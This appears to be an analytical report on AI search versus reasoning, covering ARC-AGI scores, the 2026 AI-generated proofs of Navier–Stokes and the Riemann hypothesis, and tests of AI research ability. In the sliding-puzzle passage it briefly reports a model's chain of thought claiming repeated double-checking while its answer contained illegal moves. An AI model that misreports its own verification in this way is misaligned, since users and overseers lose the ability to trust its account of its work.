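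Targeted training is the more serious objection. A developer can have a model generate millions of ARC-like puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. New puzzles will then resemble something the model has practised. ARC Prize believes this has happened with both static versions, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence includes a chain of thought in which Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's numbers for colours, such as 3 for green, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its colours.

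Even a tiny model can score moderately well on ARC-AGI-1 if it practices on puzzles in the same format. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch for an hour and a half, using only ARC puzzles and keeping the test answers hidden. It solved 44% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles, nearly as many as Greenblatt's method, but only 7% of ARC-AGI-2. Nobody would call this network generally intelligent, so a moderate score on ARC-AGI-1 is weak evidence of general reasoning.

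ARC-AGI-3 makes it harder to raise scores by training on similar games, because its private games deliberately differ from the public ones, but it doesn't rule this out. Scores rose from under 1% to over 60% in about six months, and developers could have trained on similar games during that time. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) suggests another cause for some of the rise. OpenAI changed only what its model Sol could remember between moves, and Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

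### Search effort per solved puzzle

On ARC-AGI-1, the effort has fallen a great deal:

| System | Score | Attempts per puzzle | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with Greenblatt's method, June 2024 | 50% | about 8,000 programs | – |
| o3 preview, December 2024 | 75.7% | 6 | $20–30 |
| o3 preview, December 2024 | 87.5% | 1,024 | about $4,500 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 90.5% | not published | $11.64 |

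Greenblatt's method used about 16,000 programs for each puzzle it solved, and o3 at the lower setting used about eight chains of thought. The chains averaged about 55,000 tokens, so comparing the number of attempts exaggerates the saving. The last two rows are a better comparison, where a slightly higher score cost nearly 400 times less. Methods that sample programs have also become cheaper. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists one that solves 77.1% for about $2.56 a puzzle.

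Some of this is due to cheaper computing and some to practice on similar puzzles, which moves the search into training, as self-play did for AlphaGo Zero. Sol's results are harder to explain in these ways because the model stayed the same. 凤凰网 (2026), a Chinese news site, reports that Sol's score in OpenAI's test rose from 13.3% to 38.3% while it wrote a sixth as many tokens. Apparently, it had previously spent much of its effort working out the same things again after every move.

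Astra shows a similar pattern. In the standard harness, thinking harder about each move was cheaper overall. The highest reasoning setting cost $26,098 and scored 62.7%, while the setting with no extra reasoning cost $49,791 and scored 35.2%. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used about half as many tokens in OpenAI's harness as in the standard one.

ARC Prize counts only moves in the game, not the reasoning between them, so Astra's low action counts don't mean it does less work than a person. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished.

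## The mathematical proofs of 2026

A mathematical proof can take decades to find, but a computer can check it in hours or days if somebody writes out every step. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in that much detail. Its kernel, a small program, accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms, the definitions or something already proved. Mathematicians have built Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems in Lean. If a system submits a million wrong proofs, Lean will reject them all, whereas most verifiers would accept some.

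However, Lean can only check a proof of the statement that somebody typed in. For example, dividing by zero gives zero in Lean, because every division has to give some number. Anyone who forgets this can state and prove a theorem that is true only because of that convention. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the one they meant, much as Simonis had to include the rule that numbers don't start with zero.

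In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used Lean inside its search. A language model proposed steps, Lean rejected the invalid ones, and a tree search modelled on AlphaZero chose which to extend. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and a companion system for geometry solved a fourth. Their combined score was enough for a silver medal. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and some solutions took up to three days. In 2025 experimental reasoning models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit, and human markers graded them.

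In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about placing points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) called this the first historically significant proof by an AI model. The proof used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and people improved on the result within weeks. By the start of August OpenAI had ten more results on problems that had gone a decade without progress, each for under $2,000 of computing. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them.

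### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years nobody knew whether motion that starts smoothly always stays smooth, or whether the equations can produce a singularity, in which the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered a million dollars for a proof of any one of four statements. Under statements A and B, smooth motion stays smooth when nothing pushes the fluid. Under C and D, smoothness can break down, and the proof may use a smooth outside force.

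OpenAI settled the problem in September 2026 by proving C and D. It used agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps and can use tools. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how it happened:

1. On 1 September, OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize Problems. They set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. For Navier–Stokes, they gave A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group.
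2. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on an easier problem, the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity (a fluid's internal friction). They proved that smooth motion can break down there, even without an outside force.
3. The researchers decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising problem. They moved agents over from the others and put the Euler proof into their prompts.
4. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches. After a while they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group, and wrote new prompts based on them.
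5. A group of about 10,000 agents that had received such prompts found the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write it in Lean and check it.

The solution is a swirl of fluid that spirals inwards and stretches into a thin strand. It speeds up as it shrinks, but its energy stays finite. Several terms in the equations grow without limit, but they cancel precisely enough to leave a smooth outside force.

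The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes, out of 300 billion on all the problems. Willison calculated that all 300 billion would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, which makes the Navier–Stokes share about $6.5 million. This is consistent with the "millions of dollars" that executives mentioned to reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

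The written proof is roughly 165 pages long, or about 130,000 tokens, so the agents wrote about a million times as much text as the proof contains. They can't have found it by trying every possibility. Even with only two options for each token, there would be 2^130,000 possible papers of that length, a number with more than 39,000 digits, and the agents wrote only enough text to fill about a million. Nearly all of the narrowing down must have come from what the model knew, from building on partial results and from the researchers' directions.

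Mathematicians also think and scribble far more than they publish. If a person's inner speech runs at about four tokens a second, 2,000 hours of work a year comes to 29 million tokens, and 130 billion tokens would take one person about 4,500 years. This crude conversion suggests that the agents searched far more than one person could, but perhaps no more than the whole field had, since fifty people working for 90 years would also add up to 4,500 years.

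The rumour may have narrowed the search too. It concerned Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had used LLMs to show that the Euler equations can break down with an outside force. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI turned to outside forces, an often ignored part of the official problem, after hearing about their work. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before it was released. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's Euler proof used a completely different method from the pair's, but that its Navier–Stokes proof used a similar one. Even a rumour with no mathematical content helps, because anyone who hears it learns that a solution is within reach. AlphaEvolve also did better once its users gave it the size of set that was possible.

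OpenAI mentions Lean only for the last 17 hours. If the agents didn't use it before then, they spent the previous 88 hours judging for themselves which ideas were working. In that case Lean, a perfect verifier, confirmed the proof but did little to help find it, unlike in AlphaProof, where Lean checked every step.

### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, all by an internal model. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. This time OpenAI also gave the number of problems it had tried, about 4,000, so the model made progress on roughly one in eleven.

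*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates very roughly that each result took 1 to 20 million tokens and cost $100 to $1,000. Navier–Stokes took at least 6,500 times as many tokens. A 40-page paper contains about 32,000 tokens, so a typical result would have required about 30 to 600 times that many, rather than a million times. Counting unsuccessful attempts, and assuming they also took three hours each, OpenAI used about 32 hours of computing for every problem on which it got a result.

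Three hours of a single agent's work can include many dead ends, as any long chain of thought can, but it is very different from drawing 10,000 separate answers and keeping the one that passes. Most of the results would also be hard to find by generate-and-test. Leech and colleagues counted only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results. Generate-and-test suits counterexamples because one object that breaks the rule is enough, while a general proof has to cover infinitely many objects at once.

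By Leech and colleagues' count, OpenAI described 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42%. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. At that point nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

Outsiders can't see much of how the model found these proofs. OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. Leech and colleagues object to OpenAI calling these summaries "reasoning traces". A summary could easily leave out most of the failed ideas, which one would need to count.

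The most important result in the release, on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, did not come from the standard procedure and probably took much more than three hours. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann discovered that the spacing of the prime numbers depends on where the zeta function equals zero. The inputs to this function are complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The zeros that matter all lie in a strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. Riemann's hypothesis is that they all have a real part of exactly ½.

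Until October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from regions along the edges of this strip that become narrower higher up. OpenAI's model proved that the strip contains no zeros with a real part above 7/8 and, by symmetry, none with a real part below 1/8. There are about 1.8 × 10^22 primes below 10^24. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, the new theorem limits the error in the standard estimate of this number to about 10^21. The full Riemann hypothesis, if proved, would lower that limit to about 10^12.

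### The Riemann hypothesis

Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had asked its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, though Anthropic reported in August that the attempt had produced a different result about the zeros. On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis. Their proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a larger family of functions.

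Alpöge writes in the account he published with the proof that it descends from a method by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov. Stepanov was working on a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis, about how many solutions an equation has in a finite number system, such as arithmetic on a clock with a prime number of hours. He constructed a polynomial that equals zero at every solution. If the polynomial has degree 1,000, for example, it has at most 1,000 zeros, so the equation has at most 1,000 solutions.

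A polynomial can also have repeated zeros. For example, (x − 3)^10 has ten zeros at x = 3, and mathematicians say that this zero has multiplicity ten. If Stepanov's polynomial has multiplicity ten at every solution, each solution uses up ten of its 1,000 zeros and there can be at most 100 solutions:

```
number of solutions ≤ degree / multiplicity
```

Mathematicians usually recognise a repeated zero by differentiating, since the slope is also zero there. But there is no ordinary way to differentiate a whole number, so it is hard to find anything like multiplicity among the primes.

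Alpöge thought one argument in OpenAI's October release looked like Stepanov's method without the multiplicity. He steered Claude towards combining two ideas that appeared together in a simplified problem, then identified the real setting that corresponded to it. This led them to theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetrical function into another on a different space. Each lift imitates some multiplicity, so applying each new lift to the result of the last can build up as much as the argument needs.

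The remaining question was how long the chain should be. Number theorists often study the primes through the von Mangoldt sum, which adds log p for every power of a prime p up to some limit X. If X is 10, the powers are 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, and the sum is about 7.8. The sum stays close to X, and the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the difference is never much larger than √X. Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, which is 1,000 lifts for the primes up to a million.

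Alpöge expected this to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", but added that he couldn't see what else the length could be. The square root has a precedent in Stepanov's method, where the multiplicity is also of the order of the square root of the size of the number system. Claude probably didn't find the length by trying one value after another, because testing each would have meant working out much of the remaining argument. Its suggestion looks more like the result of solving for an unknown that has to fit the rest of the problem.

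The work took about six weeks, from OpenAI's release on 6 October to the last step on 16 November (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Alpöge credits Claude with most of the work near the end. He also writes that he has little mastery of some of the mathematics, and that parts of his timeline paraphrase a summary by Claude. His account is therefore good evidence that an expert chose the direction, but weaker evidence of how Claude found the later steps. He mentions "incredible confusion", so there were presumably many wrong turns.

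He released the proof only as 17 million lines of Lean code. A prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take nearly a year to read nonstop at two minutes a page. Alpöge found that Theorem 1 began with the statement that a number other than ½ is either greater or less than ½.

Volunteers checked the code within a day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof met four conditions:

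- The formal statement is right. Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts had vetted.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same output.
- The code proves that statement and not a different one. Two independent tools confirmed the match.
- Each step is valid. Lean's own kernel accepted the proof, and so did several other checkers that different people had written in different programming languages. An error would have to get past all of them.

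Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that AI's successes can no longer be explained by selection, where a company tries 4,000 problems and solves the ones that happen to suit AI. His reason is that people had for decades named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the problem to watch. Few expected it to be solved so soon, and in July 2026 a forecasting site still put the date in the 2040s.

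### Deep Blue, AlphaGo and the search for proofs

In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador thinks Claude's approach looks like the brute force of Deep Blue. He argues that every theorem follows from the axioms, so a proof is a path through an enormous tree of possible arguments, and the hard part is the search. In mathematics the search has to be wide as well as deep, and only an AI trained on the literature of every field can search all of them at once.

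Zador tested the idea about width by mapping five proofs written in Lean. Two were by AI (Riemann and Navier–Stokes) and three were by humans, including Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He divided mathematics into 35 fields by grouping about 30,000 highly cited papers, then used software to assign each file of each proof to a field. The Riemann proof scored highest on both of his measures. Its steps covered 12 fields, and 29% of the links between steps joined different fields.

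The sample is small, and Zador warns that he is not a mathematician and that software did all the sorting. A proof of 17 million lines also has more room for different fields than a shorter one. More importantly, the map shows the finished proof, not the search that led to it. Wide reading is one way to avoid brute force, since a mathematician who knows twelve fields may recognise a useful tool that a specialist would never find by trial and error. The respondent in the 2024 exchange meant something close to this by semantic search, and the Erdős counterexample, which uses ideas from a distant field, also fits that description.

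The scale of the search is another weakness in the comparison with Deep Blue. The Navier–Stokes agents wrote 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. Deep Blue, at 200 million positions a second, would examine that many positions in about eleven minutes. A single mathematical idea takes many tokens to write down, so the agents considered far fewer than 130 billion ideas. They used vastly more computing per token than Deep Blue used per position, but most of it went into choosing what to write next.

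The mathematician Kit Yates (2026) suggests a different precedent in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. He writes that this may be mathematics' "Move 37" moment, after a move in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol that commentators at first took for a mistake. AlphaGo is the better comparison because a trained network guided its search.

Experts who have studied individual proofs disagree about how new the ideas are, mainly because the proofs differ. Number theorists including Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the quasi-Riemann proof uses, were starting to understand it within two weeks. They found no new concepts in it, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Mathematicians had long expected such a result to need new concepts.

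OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, also from October, seems more original. The conjecture is about puzzles in which every clue links two unknowns, so that the value of one determines the value of the other. If all the clues can be true together, constraint propagation solves the puzzle easily, because choosing a value for one unknown determines the others. But the conjecture implies that, if each unknown has enough possible values, it is NP-hard to tell a puzzle in which 99% of the clues can be true together from one in which at most 1% can. In his October 2026 blog post *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found a completely new construction in the proof.

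In another case, AI found a mathematical object that people may have overlooked because an influential 1996 paper claimed that no such object could exist. Mathematicians now think the paper was wrong, Quanta Magazine reports. This is a little like the matchstick puzzles, in which people fail because they obey a rule that doesn't apply. Nobody has shown that the AI used reasoning to reject the claim, though. It might have given the claim less weight than a mathematician would.

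Terence Tao had expected the Riemann hypothesis to take much longer. Zador reports that on a podcast in October Tao said it was still beyond AI, and suggested that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. In March he had said that such a problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that nobody had connected. The second possibility may turn out to describe the proof well. As far as mathematicians can tell so far, the proof needed no new type of mathematics. Torres (2026), in *No. 035* of the newsletter The Hallway Track, reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said it draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years.

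The amount of human guidance also varied. Torres cites the journalist Konstantin Kakaes, who noted that Alpöge's work with Claude took months of expert guidance, while most of OpenAI's October results came from single prompts. A good mathematician's advice can save an enormous amount of search, so the Riemann proof is weaker evidence of what Claude can do alone than its fame suggests. The October results are mostly less famous, but they are better evidence of what a model can do alone.

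### Finding a proof and understanding it

Many mathematicians were unhappy with these results, though they accepted that the proofs were correct. More than two dozen Fields Medalists signed an open letter warning that the rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematical research, as TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports. An article in Boston Review quotes the mathematician William Thurston, who held that what mathematicians accomplish is "to advance human understanding of mathematics". On this view, the 17 million lines accomplish very little because nobody can follow them.

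The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be something people can grasp and share. Mathematicians value proofs partly because a proof gives them a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, since they can in principle check every step themselves. With the Riemann proof, they have to trust Lean.

This is a good argument about what mathematicians want, but it doesn't give them much reason to doubt the theorem. De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that ordinary proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes, and that mathematicians already rely on one another outside their own specialities. Several independent checkers are probably more reliable than a few referees. The Lean proof doesn't help people understand why the Riemann hypothesis is true, but it gives them stronger grounds for believing it than most published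 papers give for their theorems.

A similar dispute followed the 1976 proof of the four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to well over a thousand cases and had a computer check them all. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that no mathematician had seen a proof. Mathematicians did understand the strategy, and the computer did only the tedious part. With the Riemann hypothesis, they have yet to work out much of the strategy from the code.

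It is tempting to conclude that a proof nobody understands must have come from brute force, but the two have little to do with each other. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin used a computer search to disprove a conjecture of Leonhard Euler, who thought that at least five fifth powers were needed to add up to another fifth power. They found this exception:

```
27^5 + 84^5 + 110^5 + 133^5 = 144^5
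```

The method was brute force, and anyone with a calculator can follow the whole proof. Alpöge and Claude, by contrast, used a chain of analogies with Stepanov's method to choose their approach, and nobody can yet follow the resulting proof. How a system chose what to try determines whether its search was blind, but people's ability to understand the proof depends on its length, the writing and how much of the mathematics they already know.

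Writing a proof clearly can be a large part of the problem. Scientific American reports that Lean confirmed Buckmaster and Alpöge's Euler proof while the LLMs' English explanation was still barely readable. The two then went through it step by step to write a version that other researchers could understand. Experts had begun to explain the 199-page quasi-Riemann proof within two weeks.

The Riemann proof will take longer to understand. Tao puts it at the far end of a range that runs from readable proofs to those that exist only in Lean, and Aaronson expects that distilling its ideas will take years, according to Torres. Zador compares it to a scientific theory that makes correct predictions but is too big to fit in anyone's head, and suggests that people feel they understand something when they can compress it. Alpöge expects the proof to be compressed a great deal, perhaps soon. He thinks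 he may have made strange and inefficient choices in the argument, and he hadn't yet looked for a shorter one when he released the proof.

Mathematicians have started work on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Plus Maths, 2026) describes how hundreds of them crowded into the main lecture theatre of Cambridge's mathematics department on 1 December to hear Thorne talk about it. If they eventually simplify the proof enough for a graduate student to read, people will understand far more about the primes. They will also see which steps were surprising, and so which ones Claude could not simply have recalled.

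## From checkable problems to general intelligence

Most of the successes so far are on problems where results can be checked reliably. The rules of chess determine who has won, an ARC-AGI-3 game shows when the player has finished a level, and Lean accepts or rejects a proof. Everyday intellectual work rarely has such a check. A restaurant owner can find out whether a second branch is a good idea by opening one, but that takes a year or two and a lot of money. If the branch fails, the owner still won't know whether the plan was bad or the roadworks outside came at the wrong time. To become AGI, LLMs with search would have to be good at problems like this too.

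### Why the ability might not carry over

The most obvious difficulty is identifying which candidates are good. An LLM can write the restaurant owner 1,000 business plans in an afternoon, but nobody can open 1,000 restaurants to compare them. A second LLM can choose among the plans, but if good plans are rare, even a small error rate means that most of the plans it approves will be bad. Search might therefore extend a model's abilities a long way in mathematics but hardly at all in management or history.

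Training runs into the same problem. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check millions of answers, so developers may have to build new training exercises for each new field they want a model to be good at. AlphaZero needed a separate training run for each game. If reasoning models are similar on a larger scale, they can become good at any field that developers prepare them for, but AGI would also have to handle unfamiliar work without such preparation.

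An LLM's weights also normally stop changing when its training ends. If it works out how a company's accounts fit together, it can leave notes for next time, but its weights stay the same. Suppose it takes 100 attempts to work out the accounts, and then two attempts to do each task that depends on them. Someone who learns can do fifty tasks in 200 attempts, while a system that starts again each time needs 5,100. Such a system lacks what researchers call continual learning. Notes help, but for a person who has done a job for six months, the right idea comes to mind without looking anything up.

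Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, has the more basic objection that LLMs are the wrong kind of algorithm. He thinks they get most of their ability from imitating human writing, whereas people invented language, science and industry without a more advanced species to copy. He therefore expects AGI to come from a different, more brain-like algorithm. The proofs of 2026 count against the strongest version of this view, because nobody had written a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for Claude to imitate. But Claude had centuries of human mathematics to draw on and a mathematician to steer it, so the proof doesn't show that LLMs could build a science from nothing.

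### Failures at easy tasks

Kaj Sotala's *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (2025) argues from tasks that LLMs should have found easy, given everything else they could do. One was a sliding puzzle with six pieces and three empty squares:

```
Start                      Target
Sun    Leaf    –           Snake  Star   Flower
Bell   Snake   Star        –      Sun    –
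–      Flower  –           Leaf   –      Bell
```

A move slides one piece into an empty square next to it, and the task is to reach the target in as few moves as possible. There are only 60,480 possible positions. Five models of the time, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, made illegal moves. In Claude's answer, pieces vanished and reappeared, although its chain of thought included claims of several rounds of double-checking. GPT-4.5 gave 30 moves as the minimum.

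The real minimum is 15, and adding up the distances proves that nothing shorter is possible. Sun, Snake and Star each start two squares from their targets, and Leaf, Bell and Flower each start three squares away, for a total of 15. An online solver found a solution of that length.

When Sotala asked Claude how to solve such puzzles in general before giving it this one, Claude wrote a program that found the 15 moves. It had a suitable method available but didn't use it until asked about methods. This supports the respondent's suggestion in the 2024 exchange that a script could get more out of a model by querying its knowledge in several ways.

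The other failures were similar. In a story about two federal agents investigating a haunted hospital, Claude suggested that they pose as health inspectors, although they had the legal authority to walk in. Models that had to ask one question at a time asked several. Sotala quotes a user who repeatedly beat o1 at tic-tac-toe with the same trick. He concluded that the models were applying familiar patterns without looking closely at the problem, and so would fail at new kinds of work. He added that later success on these tasks wouldn't change his mind, because developers could easily train models on them.

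Some of these failures soon disappeared. A commenter gave the sliding puzzle to OpenAI's o3, which solved it by writing a search program. It took longer for models to start learning from repeated losses. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a test by the research group Epoch AI in which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to get better at a complex board game over 30 attempts, even though they could write down lessons. Ou, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, reports that three newer models, Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, improved substantially on the same test over ten games, by almost as much as people did. This weakens the claim that LLMs can't learn from experience after training, though ten games is much less experience than six months in a job.

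Other weaknesses remain in some form. Kirgis and colleagues note that models had still not mastered SimpleBench, a set of trick questions, even as they reached top scores on much more technical tests. In *Brood War Bench*, Swerdlow had models play each other at the real-time strategy game StarCraft: Brood War and judged that none got beyond beginner level. Older models treated the game as turn-based and lost while still thinking, and newer models sometimes made the same mistake. GPT-6 Astra won all 18 of its games at its highest setting while making about 13 actions a minute, compared with several hundred for professionals. Some of the weakness is therefore slowness rather than poor reasoning.

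Weakness in one game is also little evidence of weakness in another. Chen (2026) found in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* that leading models went within months from barely beating this card game to winning over 90% of games at its easiest setting, but they win at most 20% at the hardest.

The LLM failures Sotala described were real but a poor guide to what LLMs would do next. Within about eighteen months, LLMs had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Failing at something a child can do is good evidence that a system lacks the full range of human abilities, but weak evidence that it can't do original work. After discussion with commenters, Sotala himself went from about 70% confident that reasoning models would leave the overall picture unchanged to at most 30%.

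### Ways around a missing check

A system doesn't have to repeat a search if developers train the model on the results. AlphaGo Zero improved this way, and so do reasoning models. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* trains the model while it is still working on a single problem, so that earlier attempts change the weights that produce later ones. The paper reports record results on almost all the problems attempted, in mathematics, computer code, algorithm design and biology. But the method is designed for problems with a continuous score, and it aims for one great solution rather than a model that does better on other problems, so each new problem still needs its own search.

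*An Evolutionary Epistemology of Post-Training* defends training on checked answers against the charge that it only recombines what was in the training data. It argues that such training is a process of variation and selection, like evolution, and can create knowledge. That may be right, but selection still requires a criterion for choosing among the variants.

A more practical reply is that people can test much of the work they value. Programmers can run software and engineers can simulate a bridge. Even the restaurant owner can check whether the figures add up, count the people who walk past the site and sell the new menu from a van for a month. But partial tests leave a lot of room for argument. In November 2026, Yudkowsky argued that selection can no longer explain AI's successes. His argument relied on the Riemann hypothesis, whose solution people could definitely test, and nobody can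 make the same argument from a business plan.

Models might also judge work that has no formal check, as editors and investors do. An imperfect judge can be good enough if the generator produces plenty of good candidates. A better generator can therefore work with a less accurate judge, unless its mistakes also become harder to spot.

Finally, search might find better learning methods. If Byrnes is right that AGI needs a different algorithm, an LLM with search could still discover it. Researchers can test a learning method by training a small model with it and measuring the result, so this research is more like AlphaEvolve's problems than like opening a restaurant. Several experiments in 2026 tested how well AI systems do such research.

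### Physics calculations

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. Five AI agents, which could run code and search the web, each tried every problem once, and the researchers marked only the final answers. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right at a total cost of $116.28, or $2.33 per problem. Several of its answers looked wrong at first, until the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions.

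People could check these answers, but the agents couldn't. Astra had no answer key to search against, so it had to judge for itself when a calculation was right. Its success also didn't come from writing more than the others:

| Agent | Correct out of 50 | Tokens written per problem |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 18,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 143,000 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 115,000 |
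| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 460,000 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 194,000 |

DeepSeek's model wrote 25 times as much as Astra but solved little more than half as many problems. This counts against the sceptical commenter's premise that LLM systems get their results by trying many candidates, at least for the strongest models on this kind of work.

The work is fairly narrow. Chandra and colleagues describe the problems as "turn-the-crank" research, in which known techniques extend an existing result. Astra still solved 46 without web access, which suggests that it had memorised much of the relevant literature. The only problem that no agent solved was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. Solving it required relaxing the terms of the question slightly, as physicists sometimes have to when their data are imprecise.

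Chandra and colleagues stress that a concrete calculation comes late in research, after somebody has built a theory and asked a good question about it. In their experience, agents are bad at replacing a problem that is too hard with an easier one that is just as interesting, and they focus on dull details when they suggest new problems. The researchers admit they can't quantify this. But by October 2026, AI agents working alone had made several notable breakthroughs in mathematics and none in physics.

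### Choosing experiments

AI research lies between mathematics and running a restaurant, because an experiment often gives a clear score but takes hours of computing. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments on eight tasks, including selecting training data and training small language models. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent carried them out. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on one high-end AI chip. The researchers recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent but had no AI help in designing experiments. They compared the models with the best expert attempt on each task.

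They compared models with experts by a compute multiplier:

```
compute multiplier = expert's computing time / model's computing time
                     (both to reach the same score)
```

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, equivalent to doing in about 17 hours what took the best expert 40. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results varied a lot between tasks. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

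AlphaZero examined tens of thousands of times as many positions as a human player, but here the AI system needed less trial and error than the people. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that search-based systems make up for poor reasoning with more attempts. However, the multiplier excludes the model's own thinking, which Jaffe and Sherburn limited only by time. When they had an earlier model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking while its experiments ran, it became about 38% more efficient, though the difference could be due to chance. It often predicted the result of an experiment in advance and set conditions for stopping it early.

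Predicting results is a way of judging an idea without testing it. Jaffe and Sherburn had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier experiments. The best models' error was about halfway between the error from repeating the last score and the lowest error that random variation allows. This supports the reply that models can judge work before any check is available, though their judgement is far from perfect.

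The experiment most directly relevant to missing checks used four of the eight tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and the data used to measure progress, and told the models only that a hidden score existed. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Opus 4.5. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, but if the estimates are about right, the models lost roughly half of their efficiency when the score was hidden. In almost every attempt, the models built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled its guess about the hidden test, while Opus 4.5 mostly reused its training data, which often predicted the real score poorly. The newer model was better at both finding the constraints and satisfying them.

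None of the 540 AI submissions that the researchers classified contained a truly new component, and neither did any of the human experts' submissions. Of the experts' submissions, 72% combined existing techniques, 20% tuned an existing recipe and 8% modified a technique. The tasks may leave little room for invention in 40 hours. The experts handled uncertainty better. The strongest of them first measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that variation, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

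Leading models' multipliers have doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled about every 15 months. The models' speed at reaching a good result is therefore improving much faster than their ability to exceed it.

### Inventing a training method

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested invention more directly. Epoch AI chose SDPO, a recent method invented by humans, in which a model learns from its previous mistakes. It asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the SDPO paper, to invent a training technique that would do as well. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing and no internet access.

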